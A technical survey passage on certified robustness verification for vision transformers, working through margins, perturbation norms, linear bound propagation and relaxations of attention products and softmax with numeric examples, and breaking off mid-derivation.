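# Certified Robustness of Vision Transformers: Proving the Decision Margin under Bounded Input Perturbations

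## The margin, the perturbation region and what counts as a certificate

A vision transformer is a neural network that classifies an image by cutting it into square patches and repeatedly mixing information between them. Like other image classifiers, it can give a wrong answer after a change to the pixels that is too small for a person to notice. Researchers usually test for this weakness by searching for such changes, but a harmful change may exist even if the search finds none. Certified robustness is a stronger property because it requires a mathematical proof that no change within a stated limit alters the prediction. Programs that build such proofs are called verifiers. What they prove depends on a few definitions, which are easiest to follow on a single image.

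### From pixels to class scores

*An Image is Worth 16x16 Words* (Dosovitskiy, Beyer and colleagues, 2020) introduced the vision transformer. A colour image from CIFAR-10, a standard dataset with ten classes such as cat and truck, has 32 × 32 pixels with three colour values each, or 3,072 numbers in total. Cutting it into patches of 16 × 16 pixels gives four patches of 768 numbers each. A learned matrix maps each patch to a vector of fixed length, its embedding. The network puts one extra learned vector, the class token, in front of the four embeddings and adds a learned position vector to each of the five. The result is a sequence of five vectors, called tokens, and every step so far is linear apart from added constants.

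The tokens then pass through a stack of layers, each made of an attention block and a feed-forward block. Layer normalisation comes before each block: it subtracts from a token the mean of its entries, divides by their standard deviation and applies a learned scale and shift. Inside the attention block, learned matrices turn every normalised token into a query q, a key k and a value v. The attention score of token i for token j is the scaled dot product

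s_ij = ⟨q_i, k_j⟩ / √d,

where d is the length of the query and key vectors. The softmax function turns the scores in row i into positive weights that sum to one, and the output for token i is the weighted average of the values:

a_ij = exp(s_ij) / Σ_r exp(s_ir), o_i = Σ_j a_ij v_j.

Suppose the five scores in a row are 2, 0, 0, 0 and 0. The first weight is then 0.65. If the second score rises to 1, the first weight falls to 0.56, even though the first score is unchanged. Every weight depends on every score in its row, and this causes much of the difficulty in proving anything about attention.

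Several such computations, called heads, run in parallel, each with its own matrices. Another matrix combines their outputs, and a residual connection adds the result to the token that entered the block. The feed-forward block handles each token separately. It applies a linear map, a nonlinear function and a second linear map, followed by another residual connection. The nonlinear function in the original design is GELU, a smooth variant of the function ReLU, where ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. After the last layer, a normalisation and a linear map turn the class token into one score per class, and the network predicts the class with the highest score.

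Dosovitskiy and colleagues' smallest model, ViT-Base, has 12 layers and 86 million parameters, and their largest has 32 layers and 632 million. Verifiers work on much smaller networks. The annual competition described in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) includes a benchmark of two vision transformers, one with two layers and one with three, each with three heads. Both use batch normalisation instead of layer normalisation. Batch normalisation is a fixed rescaling at test time, so the swap removes a nonlinear step from the proof, but the proof then applies to a modified architecture.

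### The margin and the region

Write f_j(x) for the score of class j on image x, and y for the correct class. The margin is the lead of the correct class over its closest rival:

m(x) = min over j ≠ y of f_y(x) − f_j(x).

If the correct class, "cat", scores 4.1 and its highest-scoring rival, "dog", scores 3.4, the margin is 0.7. A positive margin means that the classification is correct. Certification concerns the smallest margin in a region of perturbed images. *Stress-Testing Neural Network Verifiers with Provably Robust Instances* (Troxell, Alexandr and colleagues, 2026) defines a network as provably robust at an image exactly when that minimum is above zero. *Learning Better Certified Models from Empirically-Robust Teachers* (2026) sets out the task one rival at a time. With ten classes, there are nine score differences to minimise, each possibly with its own worst image, and all nine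 minima must be positive.

The perturbation region is the set of changed images the proof covers. Most work uses all images within a distance ε of the original, so the region's shape depends on how distance is measured. The ℓ∞ distance between two images is the largest difference in any single colour value, so an ℓ∞ ball is a box in which every value may move by up to ε independently. The ℓ2 distance is ordinary straight-line distance, the square root of the summed squared differences, so a large change to one value leaves less room for changes elsewhere.

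The size of a perturbation region depends on the norm and the input scale as well as the radius ε. Image files usually store each colour value as a whole number from 0 to 255, and networks commonly receive these numbers divided by 255. An ℓ∞ radius of ε = 1/255 then lets each of the 3,072 values change by up to one brightness step in either direction, so a value of 120 can become anything from 119 to 121. Even if only whole steps are counted, the box around one image contains 3^3072 images, more than 10^1465, which is far too many to check one at a time. A corner of the box, where every value has moved by a full step, lies at an ℓ2 distance of √3072/255, or about 0.22, from the original image. An ℓ2 ball needs that radius to cover the whole box, and one of radius 1/255 covers only a tiny part of it.

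*Vertex-Softmax* (Rezazadeh and Gholami Davoodi, 2026) also clips the box to the valid pixel range of 0 to 1. Its radius of 0.02 on MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits, is about five brightness steps.

### A minimum that has a formula, and one that needs a bound

For a linear classifier the worst case follows from a short calculation. Suppose an image had only two features, x1 and x2, and there were two classes with scores

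f_y = 2·x1 − x2 and f_j = −x1 + x2 + 0.5.

The margin is 3·x1 − 2·x2 − 0.5, which equals 0.4 at the original input (0.5, 0.3). The worst perturbation in an ℓ∞ ball of radius ε lowers x1 by ε and raises x2 by ε, which reduces the margin by 5ε. The exact minimum is 0.15 for ε = 0.05 and −0.1 for ε = 0.1, and the prediction is safe for every radius below 0.08. In general, a margin of the form A·x + c has the minimum A·x0 + c − ε‖A‖₁ around the input x0, where ‖A‖₁ is the sum of the absolute coefficients. For an ℓ2 ball, the largest reduction is ε times the Euclidean length of A, which here is √13, or about 3.61. At radius 0.1, the minimum margin is therefore about 0.04 in the ℓ2 ball, while the ℓ∞ ball of the same radius contains a misclassified point.

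Now put one nonlinear step between the features and the scores. Let t = x1 − x2 − 0.2. At the same original input t is 0, and for ε = 0.05 in the ℓ∞ norm it ranges from −0.1 to 0.1. Let the margin be

m = 0.04 + ReLU(t + 0.05) − ReLU(t).

The first ReLU is never smaller than the second because both contain the same t, so the true minimum is 0.04. But a verifier that bounds each ReLU separately ignores the shared t. Using intervals alone, it finds that the first ReLU is at least 0 and the second at most 0.1, which gives a lower bound of −0.06.

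Bounding each ReLU by a straight line preserves part of the dependence on t. Over this range, ReLU(t) stays on or below the line 0.5t + 0.05, and ReLU(t + 0.05) stays on or above the line t + 0.05. Substituting both lines gives m ≥ 0.04 + 0.5t, whose lowest value is −0.01. ReLU(t + 0.05) also stays on or above the flatter line 0.5(t + 0.05). If we use that line instead, the terms in t cancel and the bound becomes 0.015. All these bounds are correct, but only the last is positive. Replacing a nonlinear function by simpler bounds that contain it is called a relaxation, and the choice of relaxation can determine whether a proof succeeds.

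An attack searches the region for an input with a low or negative margin. In this example, it would quickly find a point with margin 0.04. Any margin an attack finds is an upper bound on the true minimum, so the true minimum lies between the lowest margin found and the certified lower bound. The gap is the difference between these two values. Here it is 0.10 for intervals, 0.05 for the first pair of lines and 0.025 for the second, and all of it comes from the relaxation. On a real network the true minimum is usually unknown, so a wide gap may come from a loose bound, a weak attack or both. A later section covers measured gaps.

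A vision transformer has many more nonlinear operations to relax than a pair of ReLUs. In *Neural Network Verification with Branch-and-Bound for General Nonlinearities*, Shi, Jin and colleagues (2024) list the nonlinear operations in their models as ReLU, products, quotients, squares, square roots and exponentials. The softmax uses exponentials and quotients, and attention multiplies queries by keys and weights by values. The next section explains how verifiers bound these operations. Verifiers need relaxation because computing exact bounds is NP-complete, as Shi and colleagues note, and the running time of every known exact algorithm can grow exponentially with the size of the problem.

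### Proved, refuted or undecided

A certificate is a proved lower bound on the margin over the whole perturbation region. The method that computes it must be sound, meaning that the bound never exceeds the true minimum margin. If the bound is positive, the prediction cannot change within the region and the case is proved. If an attack finds an input in the region with a margin of zero or less, the case is refuted, which anyone can check by running the network on that input. All other cases are undecided, whether the bound is negative or time ran out.

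The competition's scoring follows the same division. Ladner and colleagues report that a correct proof or counterexample scores ten points, an undecided case scores none and a wrong answer loses 150, so guessing raises the expected score only if the guess is right more than fifteen times in sixteen. The organisers generally do not know the true answer in advance, so when tools disagree, the tool that reports a violation has to supply a valid counterexample.

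A case can be undecided because the verifier is too weak, even when the network is robust on that region. Shi and colleagues tested a vision transformer with one layer and three heads on 67 preselected CIFAR-10 images at ε = 1/255. Their verifier certified 1 image without case-splitting and 49 with it, on the same network and regions, so at least 48 of the images left undecided without splitting were robust.

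Troxell and colleagues build networks whose robustness they can prove by hand, then test verifiers on them, so any failure to certify is due to the verifier. The pair of ReLUs above is a small version of one of their convolutional designs. For a single head of softmax attention, they ensure that the highest score in each row stays the highest throughout the region and that the class scores cannot change enough to erase the original margin.

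A failed attack doesn't prove robustness either. In *SoundnessBench*, Zhou, Shen and colleagues (2024) trained networks to misclassify chosen points while resisting attack everywhere else. They used two small vision transformers, random inputs of 5 × 5 pixels with values between −1 and 1, and a perturbation radius of 0.2. They trained the wrong class to lead by only 0.01 at each chosen point, because a larger lead made the point easier to find. They then attacked the networks with projected gradient descent (PGD), which repeatedly steps in the direction that lowers the margin and returns to the region whenever a step leaves it. They ran PGD from 1,000 starting points with 5,000 steps each, and also ran AutoAttack, a combination of several attacks. The attacks found none of the ten counterexamples planted in each transformer. In one transformer, the counterexamples were on average only 0.0007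 from the nearest correctly classified input, compared with the region's radius of 0.2.

These networks are artificial, so the experiment doesn't measure how often ordinary training leaves such pockets. It does show that a failed attack, even a very long one, doesn't prove robustness. It also showed that the 2023 version of a verifier called Marabou was unsound, because it returned "verified" for 90% of the planted cases in one transformer and for all of them in the other.

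*No Soundness in the Real World* (2025) defines a method as sound if every property it declares true is true, and complete if it declares every true property true. In practice, according to *Cascading Robustness Verification* (Sidibomma and Samavi, 2026), a complete method always reaches a definite yes or no if given enough time. Incomplete methods use relaxations and run faster, but they may fail to certify inputs that are robust. Of these, the interval calculation above needs the least computation.

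Splitting the example at t = 0 shows how a complete method can close the gap. For t ≤ 0 the second ReLU is exactly zero, and the bound is 0.04. For t ≥ 0 both ReLUs are linear, and the margin is 0.09 throughout. The smaller value, 0.04, is the exact minimum margin. This works because ReLU networks, which most complete methods assume, are piecewise linear. The exponential in the softmax is not, so no amount of splitting makes it exactly linear on each piece. A complete method can also reach its time limit and leave a case undecided, as an incomplete method can.

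The certificates described so far are deterministic, so they hold without exception if the method is sound and its arithmetic and software are correct. Randomised smoothing gives a probabilistic certificate. It adds random noise to many copies of an image and takes the class that the network predicts most often. Since a computer can draw only finitely many noisy copies, the guarantee holds at a stated confidence level. The guarantee applies to the classifier averaged over noise, so the original network may still change its answer inside the certified region. A proof can also cover only part of a network. Rezazadeh and Gholami Davoodi solve one step of the attention computation exactly and claim exactness only for that step, though they use it to compute lower bounds for whole small networks.

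### Counting certified images

Certified accuracy is the share of all test images that the network classifies correctly and the verifier certifies. Robust accuracy under attack is the share that stays correctly classified under a specific attack. The true share of robust images lies between these two values.

Figures from Ladner and colleagues for convolutional networks, which have no attention, show how much uncertainty undecided images can leave about the true robust share. They ran the verifier α,β-CROWN on all 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images, with a limit of 1,000 seconds per image. At ε = 2/255, one network reached a certified accuracy of 66.04%, with 6.58% of the images undecided. A wider version reached 60.28%, with 14.33% undecided. If every other image received a definite verdict, the true robust share is between 66.04% and 72.62% for the first network and between 60.28% and 74.61% for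 the second, so the wider network may be more robust despite its lower certified accuracy.

A certification rate is the share of a preselected set of images, usually the correctly classified ones, that the verifier certifies. One of Rezazadeh and Gholami Davoodi's experiments covers 500 evaluations on Fashion-MNIST, a dataset of clothing images. The networks classified the image correctly in 358 of them, and the verifier certified 70. The certified accuracy is therefore 14.0% (70 of 500) and the certification rate is 19.6% (70 of 358).

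Stricter preselection can move the rate in either direction. Shi and colleagues removed images on which PGD succeeded, which raises the rate, and images that a basic verifier could already certify, which lowers it. Their rate of 49 out of 67 is a good measure of progress on hard cases, but it cannot be converted into a certified accuracy without knowing how many images each filter removed. The competition's vision transformer benchmark filters its images in a similar way and keeps 100 per network. A tool that certified all 100 for the two-layer network would have a certification rate of 100%, but the network's certified accuracy cannot exceed 59.78%, its accuracy on unperturbed images.

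## Carrying linear bounds through a transformer

To prove that a margin stays positive over a whole region of images, a verifier goes through the network one operation at a time and bounds the values that each intermediate number can take. The simplest bounds are two constants, one lower and one upper. Most verifiers for transformers use a lower and an upper bound that are linear functions of the pixels, which are more precise.

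### Interval bounds

Interval bound propagation keeps a lower and an upper bound on every value the network computes. The bounds of a sum are the sums of the bounds, and multiplying by a negative constant swaps the lower and upper bounds. For an increasing function such as ReLU or the exponential, applying the function to the input's bounds gives the output's bounds. The bounds on a product of two values are the smallest and largest of the four products of their bounds. One pass from the pixels to the class scores gives a lower bound on the margin.

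As with the pair of ReLUs in the previous section, the ranges don't show when two quantities depend on the same input. Suppose x lies between −1 and 1 and a block computes −0.5x, which a residual connection adds to x. The sum is 0.5x, so it lies between −0.5 and 0.5. Interval arithmetic adds [−1, 1] to [−0.5, 0.5] and gets [−1.5, 1.5], which is three times too wide. A transformer has two residual connections in every layer, and the excess width from one layer is passed on to the next.

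### Substituting backwards

Linear bound propagation keeps track of how a network's intermediate values depend on the same input. Huan Zhang and colleagues introduced it in 2018 for feed-forward networks under the name CROWN. A 2020 software library, auto_LiRPA, extended it to any network that is a graph of basic operations, including networks with residual connections.

A network with two inputs is enough to show the steps. Let the inputs be x1 = 0.5 and x2 = 0.4, each free to move by ε = 0.1, and let

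z1 = x1 + x2 − 0.8, z2 = x1 − x2, m = 0.28 + ReLU(z1) − ReLU(z2).

Both z1 and z2 range from −0.1 to 0.3, so each ReLU output lies between 0 and 0.3. Interval bounds therefore give m ≥ 0.28 − 0.3 = −0.02, which doesn't prove that m is positive.

CROWN starts at the margin and works back towards the inputs. It first encloses each ReLU between two lines. On the range from −0.1 to 0.3, the line 0.75z + 0.075 passes through both endpoints and stays on or above ReLU(z), and the line z stays on or below it. The sign of the coefficient decides which line to use. ReLU(z1) enters the margin with a plus sign, so a lower bound on the margin needs its lower line. ReLU(z2) enters with a minus sign, so it needs the upper line. Substituting both gives

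m ≥ 0.205 + z1 − 0.75·z2.

The next step back is linear, so the substitution is exact:

m ≥ 0.25·x1 + 1.75·x2 − 0.595.

Here x1 has coefficient 1 through z1 and −0.75 through z2, so most of its effect cancels. The right-hand side has the form A·x + c, so its minimum over the ℓ∞ ball is again A·x0 − ε‖A‖₁ + c. This equals 0.825 − 0.1 × 2 − 0.595 = 0.03, which is positive, so the prediction is safe. The true minimum is 0.08.

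A deeper network repeats the same step. Suppose the bound so far is m ≥ A_i·h_i + c, where h_i holds the outputs of layer i, and suppose each of those outputs lies between the linear functions a_L·h_(i−1) + b_L and a_U·h_(i−1) + b_U of the layer before. Write A_i⁺ for the positive coefficients and A_i⁻ for the negative ones, with zeros elsewhere. The new coefficients are then

A_(i−1) = A_i⁺·a_L + A_i⁻·a_U,

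and A_i⁺·b_L + A_i⁻·b_U joins the constant. Where a residual connection sends one number along two paths, the coefficients from both paths add up, which is why the sum x − 0.5x causes no loss here.

The linear bounds on a nonlinear function depend on the range of its input, so the verifier needs those ranges first. It gets them by treating each intermediate value as an output and running a separate backward pass from it. Both the number of passes and their length grow with depth, so the total work grows roughly with the square of the number of layers.

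The lower line for a ReLU can also be chosen, since any line αz with α between 0 and 1 never exceeds ReLU(z) on the range above. With α = 1 the example gave 0.03, and with α = 0.75 it gives 0.055. α-CROWN, from 2021, treats all such slopes in a network as parameters and optimizes them by gradient steps on the final bound. Every slope between 0 and 1 gives a valid bound, so the result is sound wherever the search stops.

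### The product of two varying quantities

A ReLU has one input, but in the products inside attention both factors depend on the image. The surface xy has the shape of a saddle, and a linear bound on it is a plane. If x lies in [l_x, u_x] and y in [l_y, u_y], there are two natural lower planes and two natural upper ones:

- xy ≥ l_y·x + l_x·y − l_x·l_y
- xy ≥ u_y·x + u_x·y − u_x·u_y
- xy ≤ u_y·x + l_x·y − l_x·u_y
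- xy ≤ l_y·x + u_x·y − u_x·l_y

The first bound holds because x − l_x and y − l_y are never negative, so their product (x − l_x)(y − l_y) is never negative either. Expanding this product gives the inequality. The product also equals the slack, the distance between the bound and the true value. The other three planes come from the other three pairs of factors.

For x and y both in [−1, 1], the planes take these values at the centre and at three of the corners:

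| Point (x, y) | Product xy | −x − y − 1 (lower) | x + y − 1 (lower) | x − y + 1 (upper) | −x + y + 1 (upper) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | 0 | −1 | −1 | 1 | 1 |
| (1, 1) | 1 | −3 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| (−1, −1) | 1 | 1 | −3 | 1 | 1 |
| (1, −1) | −1 | −1 | −1 | 3 | −1 |

At the origin the product is 0, but the planes only bound it between −1 and 1. No other planes give tighter bounds there. The product equals −1 at (1, −1) and (−1, 1), so any lower plane must be at or below −1 at both points, and therefore also at their midpoint, the origin. By the same argument, any upper plane must be at or above 1 at the origin, because the product equals 1 at (1, 1) and (−1, −1).

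At the midpoint of any such rectangle, the slack equals the half-width of x times the half-width of y. An attention score is the sum of d products, one for each entry of the query and key vectors, divided by √d. If d is 64 and every entry can move by 0.1 either way, the slack at the midpoint is 64 × 0.01 / 8 = 0.08 on each side. If every entry can move by 0.5, the slack is 2, which is enough to change the exponential of the score by a factor of 7.4. Ranges five times as wide produce 25 times the slack, while the change the perturbation actually causes grows at first only in proportion to the width. This is one reason linear bounds work well for very small perturbations and deteriorate quickly as the region grows.

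The planes also do not account for any dependence between x and y, although queries and keys are computed from the same pixels. In the extreme case x = y, the product is a square and is never negative, but the lower planes still give a bound of −1 at the origin.

### The first verifier for transformers

In *Robustness Verification for Transformers*, Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2020) built the first verifier for transformers from these parts. They looked for the planes that leave the least volume between each plane and the surface. The two lower planes leave equal volumes, as do the two upper ones, so they used the first of each pair everywhere. They split the softmax into exponentials, a sum, a reciprocal and a product, and bounded each separately.

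Attention also adds computation to the backward pass because every output token depends on every input token. With n tokens and m steps in the network, a purely backward method needs on the order of m²n² coefficient matrices. The 2020 verifier therefore works forward inside attention, writing the queries, keys and values as linear functions of the network's input and carrying these through the products and the softmax. A backward pass from a later layer stops at the attention output and substitutes the linear functions already computed there. This reduces the number of matrices to the order of m²n.

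In a test on small models trained on Yelp reviews, Shi and colleagues measured the certified radius, the largest ε for which the proof succeeds. The purely backward method took 140 seconds and reached an average ℓ2 radius of 0.947. The mixed method took 26 seconds and reached 0.946. A purely forward method took 12 seconds but reached only 0.599. Its bounds are looser because it bounds every intermediate number before combining them, so positive and negative effects of the same input are less likely to cancel. The mixed method saves time by assuming that only a few input tokens vary, so much of the saving is lost on images, where a perturbation changes every patch at once.

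All of these experiments used text. The models had one to three layers and judged whether a review from Yelp, or a sentence from a film review in the Stanford Sentiment Treebank (SST), was positive or negative. A word enters such a model as a vector, its embedding. The perturbation region contained all vectors within ε of one word's embedding, with the other words fixed. For comparison, Shi and colleagues also searched the vocabulary for the nearest replacement word that changed the prediction. The averages for ten Yelp reviews in the ℓ∞ norm were:

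| Layers | Certified radius, interval bounds | Certified radius, linear bounds | Distance to nearest class-changing word |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.00031 | 0.043 | 0.155 |
| 2 | 0.00000022 | 0.013 | 0.161 |
| 3 | 0.00000000071 | 0.006 | 0.187 |

Each added layer divides the radius that interval bounds certify by several hundred or more, which makes them useless for all but the smallest ordinary transformers. The radius from linear bounds shrinks much less, but it still falls from 27% of the distance to the nearest class-changing word to 3%. On SST it fell less, from 32% to 13%. These percentages may overstate how loose the bounds are, because the region also contains vectors that correspond to no word, and some of them may change the prediction at a smaller distance than any real word does.

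The bounds loosen with depth because slack in one layer widens the ranges in the next, and wider ranges force looser lines and planes. When two variables are multiplied, the slack grows with the product of the widths of their ranges. The average ℓ2 radius on Yelp also fell when two words could vary instead of one, from 0.483 to 0.290 with one layer and from 0.072 to 0.035 with three, although the two-word tests used shorter sentences. Part of that fall reflects lower robustness in the model itself, since two varying words give an attacker more freedom.

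### Layer normalisation

The models in the table used layer normalisation without the usual division by the standard deviation. Subtracting the mean is linear, so linear bounds pass through it without loss. Computing the standard deviation requires squaring every entry and then taking a square root, and dividing by it requires a reciprocal and another product of two varying quantities.

Most of the trouble in layer normalization comes from squaring the entries to compute the standard deviation. Suppose an entry ranges from −0.1 to 0.3 after the mean is subtracted. Its square reaches zero within that range, so any sloped line below the square would be negative somewhere, where the square root is undefined. The lower bound therefore has to be the constant 0. If the ranges of all entries in a token cross zero, only the small constant added under the root to prevent division by zero keeps the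 lower bound on the standard deviation positive. If that constant is 0.000001, the proof has to allow for a divisor of 0.001, which multiplies every entry by 1,000.

Shi and colleagues measured the effect by training models with and without the division. With standard layer normalisation, a one-layer Yelp model had an average certified ℓ2 radius of 0.019, about 0.1% of the distance to the nearest class-changing word. Without the division, the radius was 0.483, or 48% of that distance. The percentages are the fairer comparison because the nearest class-changing word was about fifteen times farther away in the standard model. Accuracy hardly changed, going from 91.7% to 91.5% on Yelp and from 83.0% to 83.2% on SST.

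Most later work kept this simplification. The verifiers for text recognisers and for deeper text models described below use normalisation without the standard deviation, and the competition's vision transformers use batch normalisation. The 2024 vision transformers of Shi and colleagues, however, include the squares and square roots that a standard deviation requires. Removing the division makes a network much easier to certify and reduces accuracy only slightly on these small tasks, but the certificates hold only for the altered networks.

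### Zonotopes, and text in images

In 2021, Bonaert and colleagues introduced DeepT, a verifier that instead represents the possible values in each layer with a zonotope. In a zonotope, each number is expressed as a centre plus a weighted sum of noise variables, each of which varies within fixed limits. Numbers can share noise variables, which preserves some of the dependence between them. *Parameterized Abstract Interpretation for Transformer Verification* (Huang, Wei and colleagues, 2026) reports that DeepT is considerably faster than the 2020 verifier with its backward pass but doesn't certify more.

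*STR-Cert* (Shao, Fesser and Kwiatkowska, 2024) extends linear bounds to vision transformers that read text in photographs, such as the words on shop signs. The method builds on DeepPoly, which they describe as algorithmically equivalent to CROWN. The steps that turn an image into tokens are linear, so bounding them loses no precision. The verifier treats the patch embedding as a convolution with a stride of one patch width. The normalisation in their model only subtracts the mean, so its bounds are also exact.

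A text recogniser outputs a character for each position, and the predicted word stays the same only if the correct character keeps the highest score at every position up to the end marker. A certificate for one image therefore has to cover the margin at each of these positions. The vision transformer had five layers and about 700,000 parameters. The published pretrained versions of the same design were too large to certify.

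Shao and colleagues tested the first 200 correctly classified images from each of six datasets, with perturbations bounded in the ℓ∞ norm. The vision transformer's certification rate, averaged over the datasets, was 97% at ε = 0.001, 71% at 0.003, 55% at 0.005 and 26% at 0.01. At the largest radius, the rate ranged from 11.5% to 41.5% across datasets. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, a radius of 0.001 is about a quarter of one brightness step, and 0.01 is about two and a half steps.

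Two recognisers built on recurrent networks, which process a sequence one step at a time, had average certification rates of 40% and 29% at ε = 0.005. They took 49 and 92 seconds per image, compared with 14 for the vision transformer. Each character that a recurrent network reads or writes adds to the depth the verifier has to bound, so the bounds get looser as the word gets longer. The vision transformer predicts all characters in parallel, and its certification rate fell less on long words.

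All three recognisers learned from images that an attack had altered, a method called adversarial training. This raised the certification rate considerably but lowered accuracy. For the vision transformer, the certification rate at ε = 0.003 stopped improving once the training perturbations reached about 0.025, while accuracy kept falling.

### Choosing between the planes

The 2020 verifier always used the same lower plane for a product, although the other one leaves equal volume. Which of them gives the better final bound depends on what the network does with the product afterwards. Take x and y in [−1, 1] again and let the margin be

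m = xy + x + y + 2.

With the lower plane −x − y − 1, the x and y terms cancel and the bound is m ≥ 1, the exact minimum. With the other lower plane, x + y − 1, the bound is m ≥ 2x + 2y + 1, which can be as low as −3. If the margin is xy − x − y + 2 instead, the second plane gives the exact minimum and the first gives the loose bound. No rule based only on the ranges of x and y can choose the better plane in both cases.

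In their 2024 work, Shi and colleagues extended the α-CROWN idea to products. Any weighted average of two valid lower planes is itself a valid lower plane, so each product gets a parameter α between 0 and 1 that moves the bound from one plane to the other. On the square from −1 to 1, the lower planes become

xy ≥ (1 − 2α)(x + y) − 1,

where α = 1 and α = 0 give the two original planes and α = ½ gives the flat bound −1. A second parameter does the same for the upper planes. The verifier then adjusts all parameters by gradient steps to raise the lower bound on the margin.

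Tuning alone gave a modest gain on image models. Shi and colleagues tested four vision transformers on preselected CIFAR-10 images, none of which plain CROWN could certify. Tuning the relaxations, without case-splitting, certified 22 of 300 cases. The number is low partly because the planes give −1 at the origin of the square for every value of α, so tuning cannot reduce the slack there.

Huang and colleagues tested the same interpolation on text models against a second family of planes. For the second family, they first derived the best curved lower bound on the product, "best" meaning the one with the smallest average slack among convex quadratic functions. On the square from −1 to 1 it is

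xy ≥ (x + y)²/2 − 1.

The surface on the right curves upwards, so each of its tangent planes is also a valid lower bound on xy, with the point of contact as the adjustable parameter. The curved bound has an average slack of 2/3 on this square, compared with 1 for the original planes and all their averages. Its tangent planes, however, never bound the product itself more tightly than those planes do. The tangent plane at x + y = s is s(x + y) − s²/2 − 1. For s between −1 and 1, it lies s²/2 below the averaged plane with the same slope. For steeper slopes, it lies on or below one of the two original planes.

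The experimental results are mostly consistent with this. Huang and colleagues used the 2020 design, with models of one to three layers and one varying word. They measured certified radii for 60 pairs of a text and a word position from Yelp and 50 from SST. On the three-layer Yelp model in the ℓ∞ norm, the average radius was 0.0103 with the fixed planes, 0.0107 with tangent planes and 0.0112 with interpolated planes. Interpolation increased the average radius by about 9% over the fixed planes on this model, compared with 5% on the one-layer Yelp model and 3% on the three-layer SST model. Their methods gave a larger radius than the fixed planes in more than 85% of cases.

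Interpolation did worse than the fixed planes in some cases, mostly on the one-layer SST model. The interpolated family includes the fixed planes, so the best parameters should never do worse, but gradient steps can end at a poor combination. Tuning also takes longer, up to 100 seconds per case on three-layer models, compared with at most 21 seconds for fixed planes.

### Both planes at once

The maximum of the two lower planes bounds the product xy more tightly than any average of them. When x and y each range from −1 to 1, the planes are −x − y − 1 and x + y − 1, and their maximum equals xy at all four corners of the square. But this maximum is not linear, and carrying every combination of planes through the network would take exponential time.

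Liu, Zhang and Zhao (2026), in *Precise Verification of Transformers through ReLU-Catalyzed Abstraction Refinement*, start from this maximum in a method called BuFFeT. If P1 and P2 are the two lower planes, their maximum is

P1 + ReLU(P2 − P1).

Verifiers already have many ways to bound a ReLU. Replacing the ReLU with the lower line α(P2 − P1) gives (1 − α)P1 + αP2, again a weighted average of the two planes. BuFFeT therefore gets the same family of bounds as the 2024 interpolation, but the ReLU form allows α to be chosen with techniques from ordinary ReLU networks.

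The fast version of BuFFeT borrows a rule from DeepPoly. It takes P2 if the range of P2 − P1 extends further above zero than below, and P1 if it extends further below. As published, the rule always produces a tie, because Liu and colleagues compute the range from the separate ranges of x and y. On any such rectangle, P2 − P1 runs from −w to w, where w is the width of x's range times the width of y's. The gains they report for the fast version presumably come from tighter ranges in the software or from how it breaks ties. The slow version tunes every α by gradient steps and stops as soon as the lower bound on the margin is positive.

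The tests again used only text, with the same two datasets and one varying word, here measuring changes in the ℓ1 norm, the sum of their absolute values. They covered 1,400 cases on models with up to six layers and on TinyBERT, a compact four-layer language model. With one layer, BuFFeT and the 2020 verifier certified similar radii. With six layers, the fast version certified up to 1.8 times the radius of the 2020 verifier, and the slow version up to 3.6 times. On TinyBERT, the largest ratio was about 2.7. These figures are maximums, so they aren't comparable with the average gains of Huang and colleagues. They do fit the pattern that better planes matter more in deeper networks, where reducing slack in one layer also narrows the ranges for every later layer.

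On the six-layer SST model, finding the largest certified radius took an average of 11 seconds with the 2020 verifier, 13 with the fast version and 974 with the slow one. In one case, the slow version started from random parameters with a negative bound, reached a positive bound after about 100 steps and exceeded the 2020 verifier's bound after about 600. In another, the 2020 verifier failed and the slow version succeeded after about 800 steps.

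Better planes for products do not reduce the slack in the softmax. In a small test on a three-layer SST model at a fixed radius, Liu and colleagues combined the slow version of BuFFeT with a tighter softmax relaxation by Wei and colleagues. The softmax relaxation alone improved the lower bound on the margin by an average of 1.18% over the 2020 verifier, BuFFeT alone by 0.46%, and the two together by 1.61%. The combined gain is almost the sum of the separate ones, so the two methods remove largely different slack.

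## Bounding the softmax

Linear bounds on the queries and keys give the verifier an interval for each attention score. The verifier then has to bound the softmax of these scores. There are several ways to do this, and one version of the problem can be solved exactly in a fraction of a second.

### The score-box problem

Suppose a backward pass from the margin has reached the output of an attention head. For one row with K tokens, the bound so far contains the sum

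a_1·z_1 + … + a_K·z_K,

where a_j is the attention weight of token j, and z_j is its value vector multiplied by the coefficients that the pass has accumulated. The weights are never negative, so replacing each z_j by a lower bound c_j can only lower the sum. The verifier also has an interval [l_j, u_j] for each score s_j. These intervals form the score box, which allows every combination of scores, including combinations that no image in the perturbation region produces. The remaining task is to find the minimum over the box of

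c·softmax(s) = Σ c_j exp(s_j) / Σ exp(s_j).

The smallest interesting case has two tokens, with c = (0, 1) and both scores in [−1, 1]. The objective is the weight of the second token, 1/(1 + exp(s_1 − s_2)). Its minimum is 1/(1 + e²), or about 0.12, at s_1 = 1 and s_2 = −1.

With more tokens, the minimum of the weighted sum is harder to find. Suppose three tokens have c = (0, 1, 3), and each exp(s_j) ranges from 1 to 3. Each softmax weight can fall to 1/7, so minimizing the terms separately gives a lower bound of 1/7 + 3/7, or about 0.57. The weights cannot all be that low at once, because they must sum to one. Adding that constraint, and the fact that no weight can exceed 0.6, raises the bound to about 0.69. The true minimum is 0.8, so a method that bounds the weights before multiplying by c gives a looser bound than necessary.

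### Relaxing the exponential and the division separately

The 2020 verifier of Shi and colleagues bounds the exponentials, their sum, the reciprocal and the final product in turn. The exponential and the reciprocal both curve upwards, so the chord between the endpoints of an interval bounds the curve from above and any tangent bounds it from below. The sum of exponentials is a denominator, so its lower bound must stay positive, but a tangent that touches the exponential too far to the right drops below zero at the left end of the interval. Shi and colleagues therefore place the point of contact at the midpoint or just under one unit from the left end, whichever is further left. On a wide interval, this tangent is much flatter than most of the curve.

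DeepT, the zonotope verifier from 2021, uses the equivalent formula

a_i = 1 / (1 + Σ_{j≠i} exp(s_j − s_i)),

which leaves no product to relax. Wei, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Convex Bounds on the Softmax Function with Applications to Robustness Verification*, combine the better choices of both verifiers into one baseline.

In the two-token example, let t = s_1 − s_2, which runs from −2 to 2. The chord gives exp(t) ≤ 3.76 + 1.81t, so the denominator q = 1 + exp(t) is at most 4.76 + 1.81t. The tangent to 1/q at q = 4.19 gives 1/q ≥ 0.477 − 0.057q. Substituting the first bound into the second yields

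a_2 ≥ 0.206 − 0.103t.

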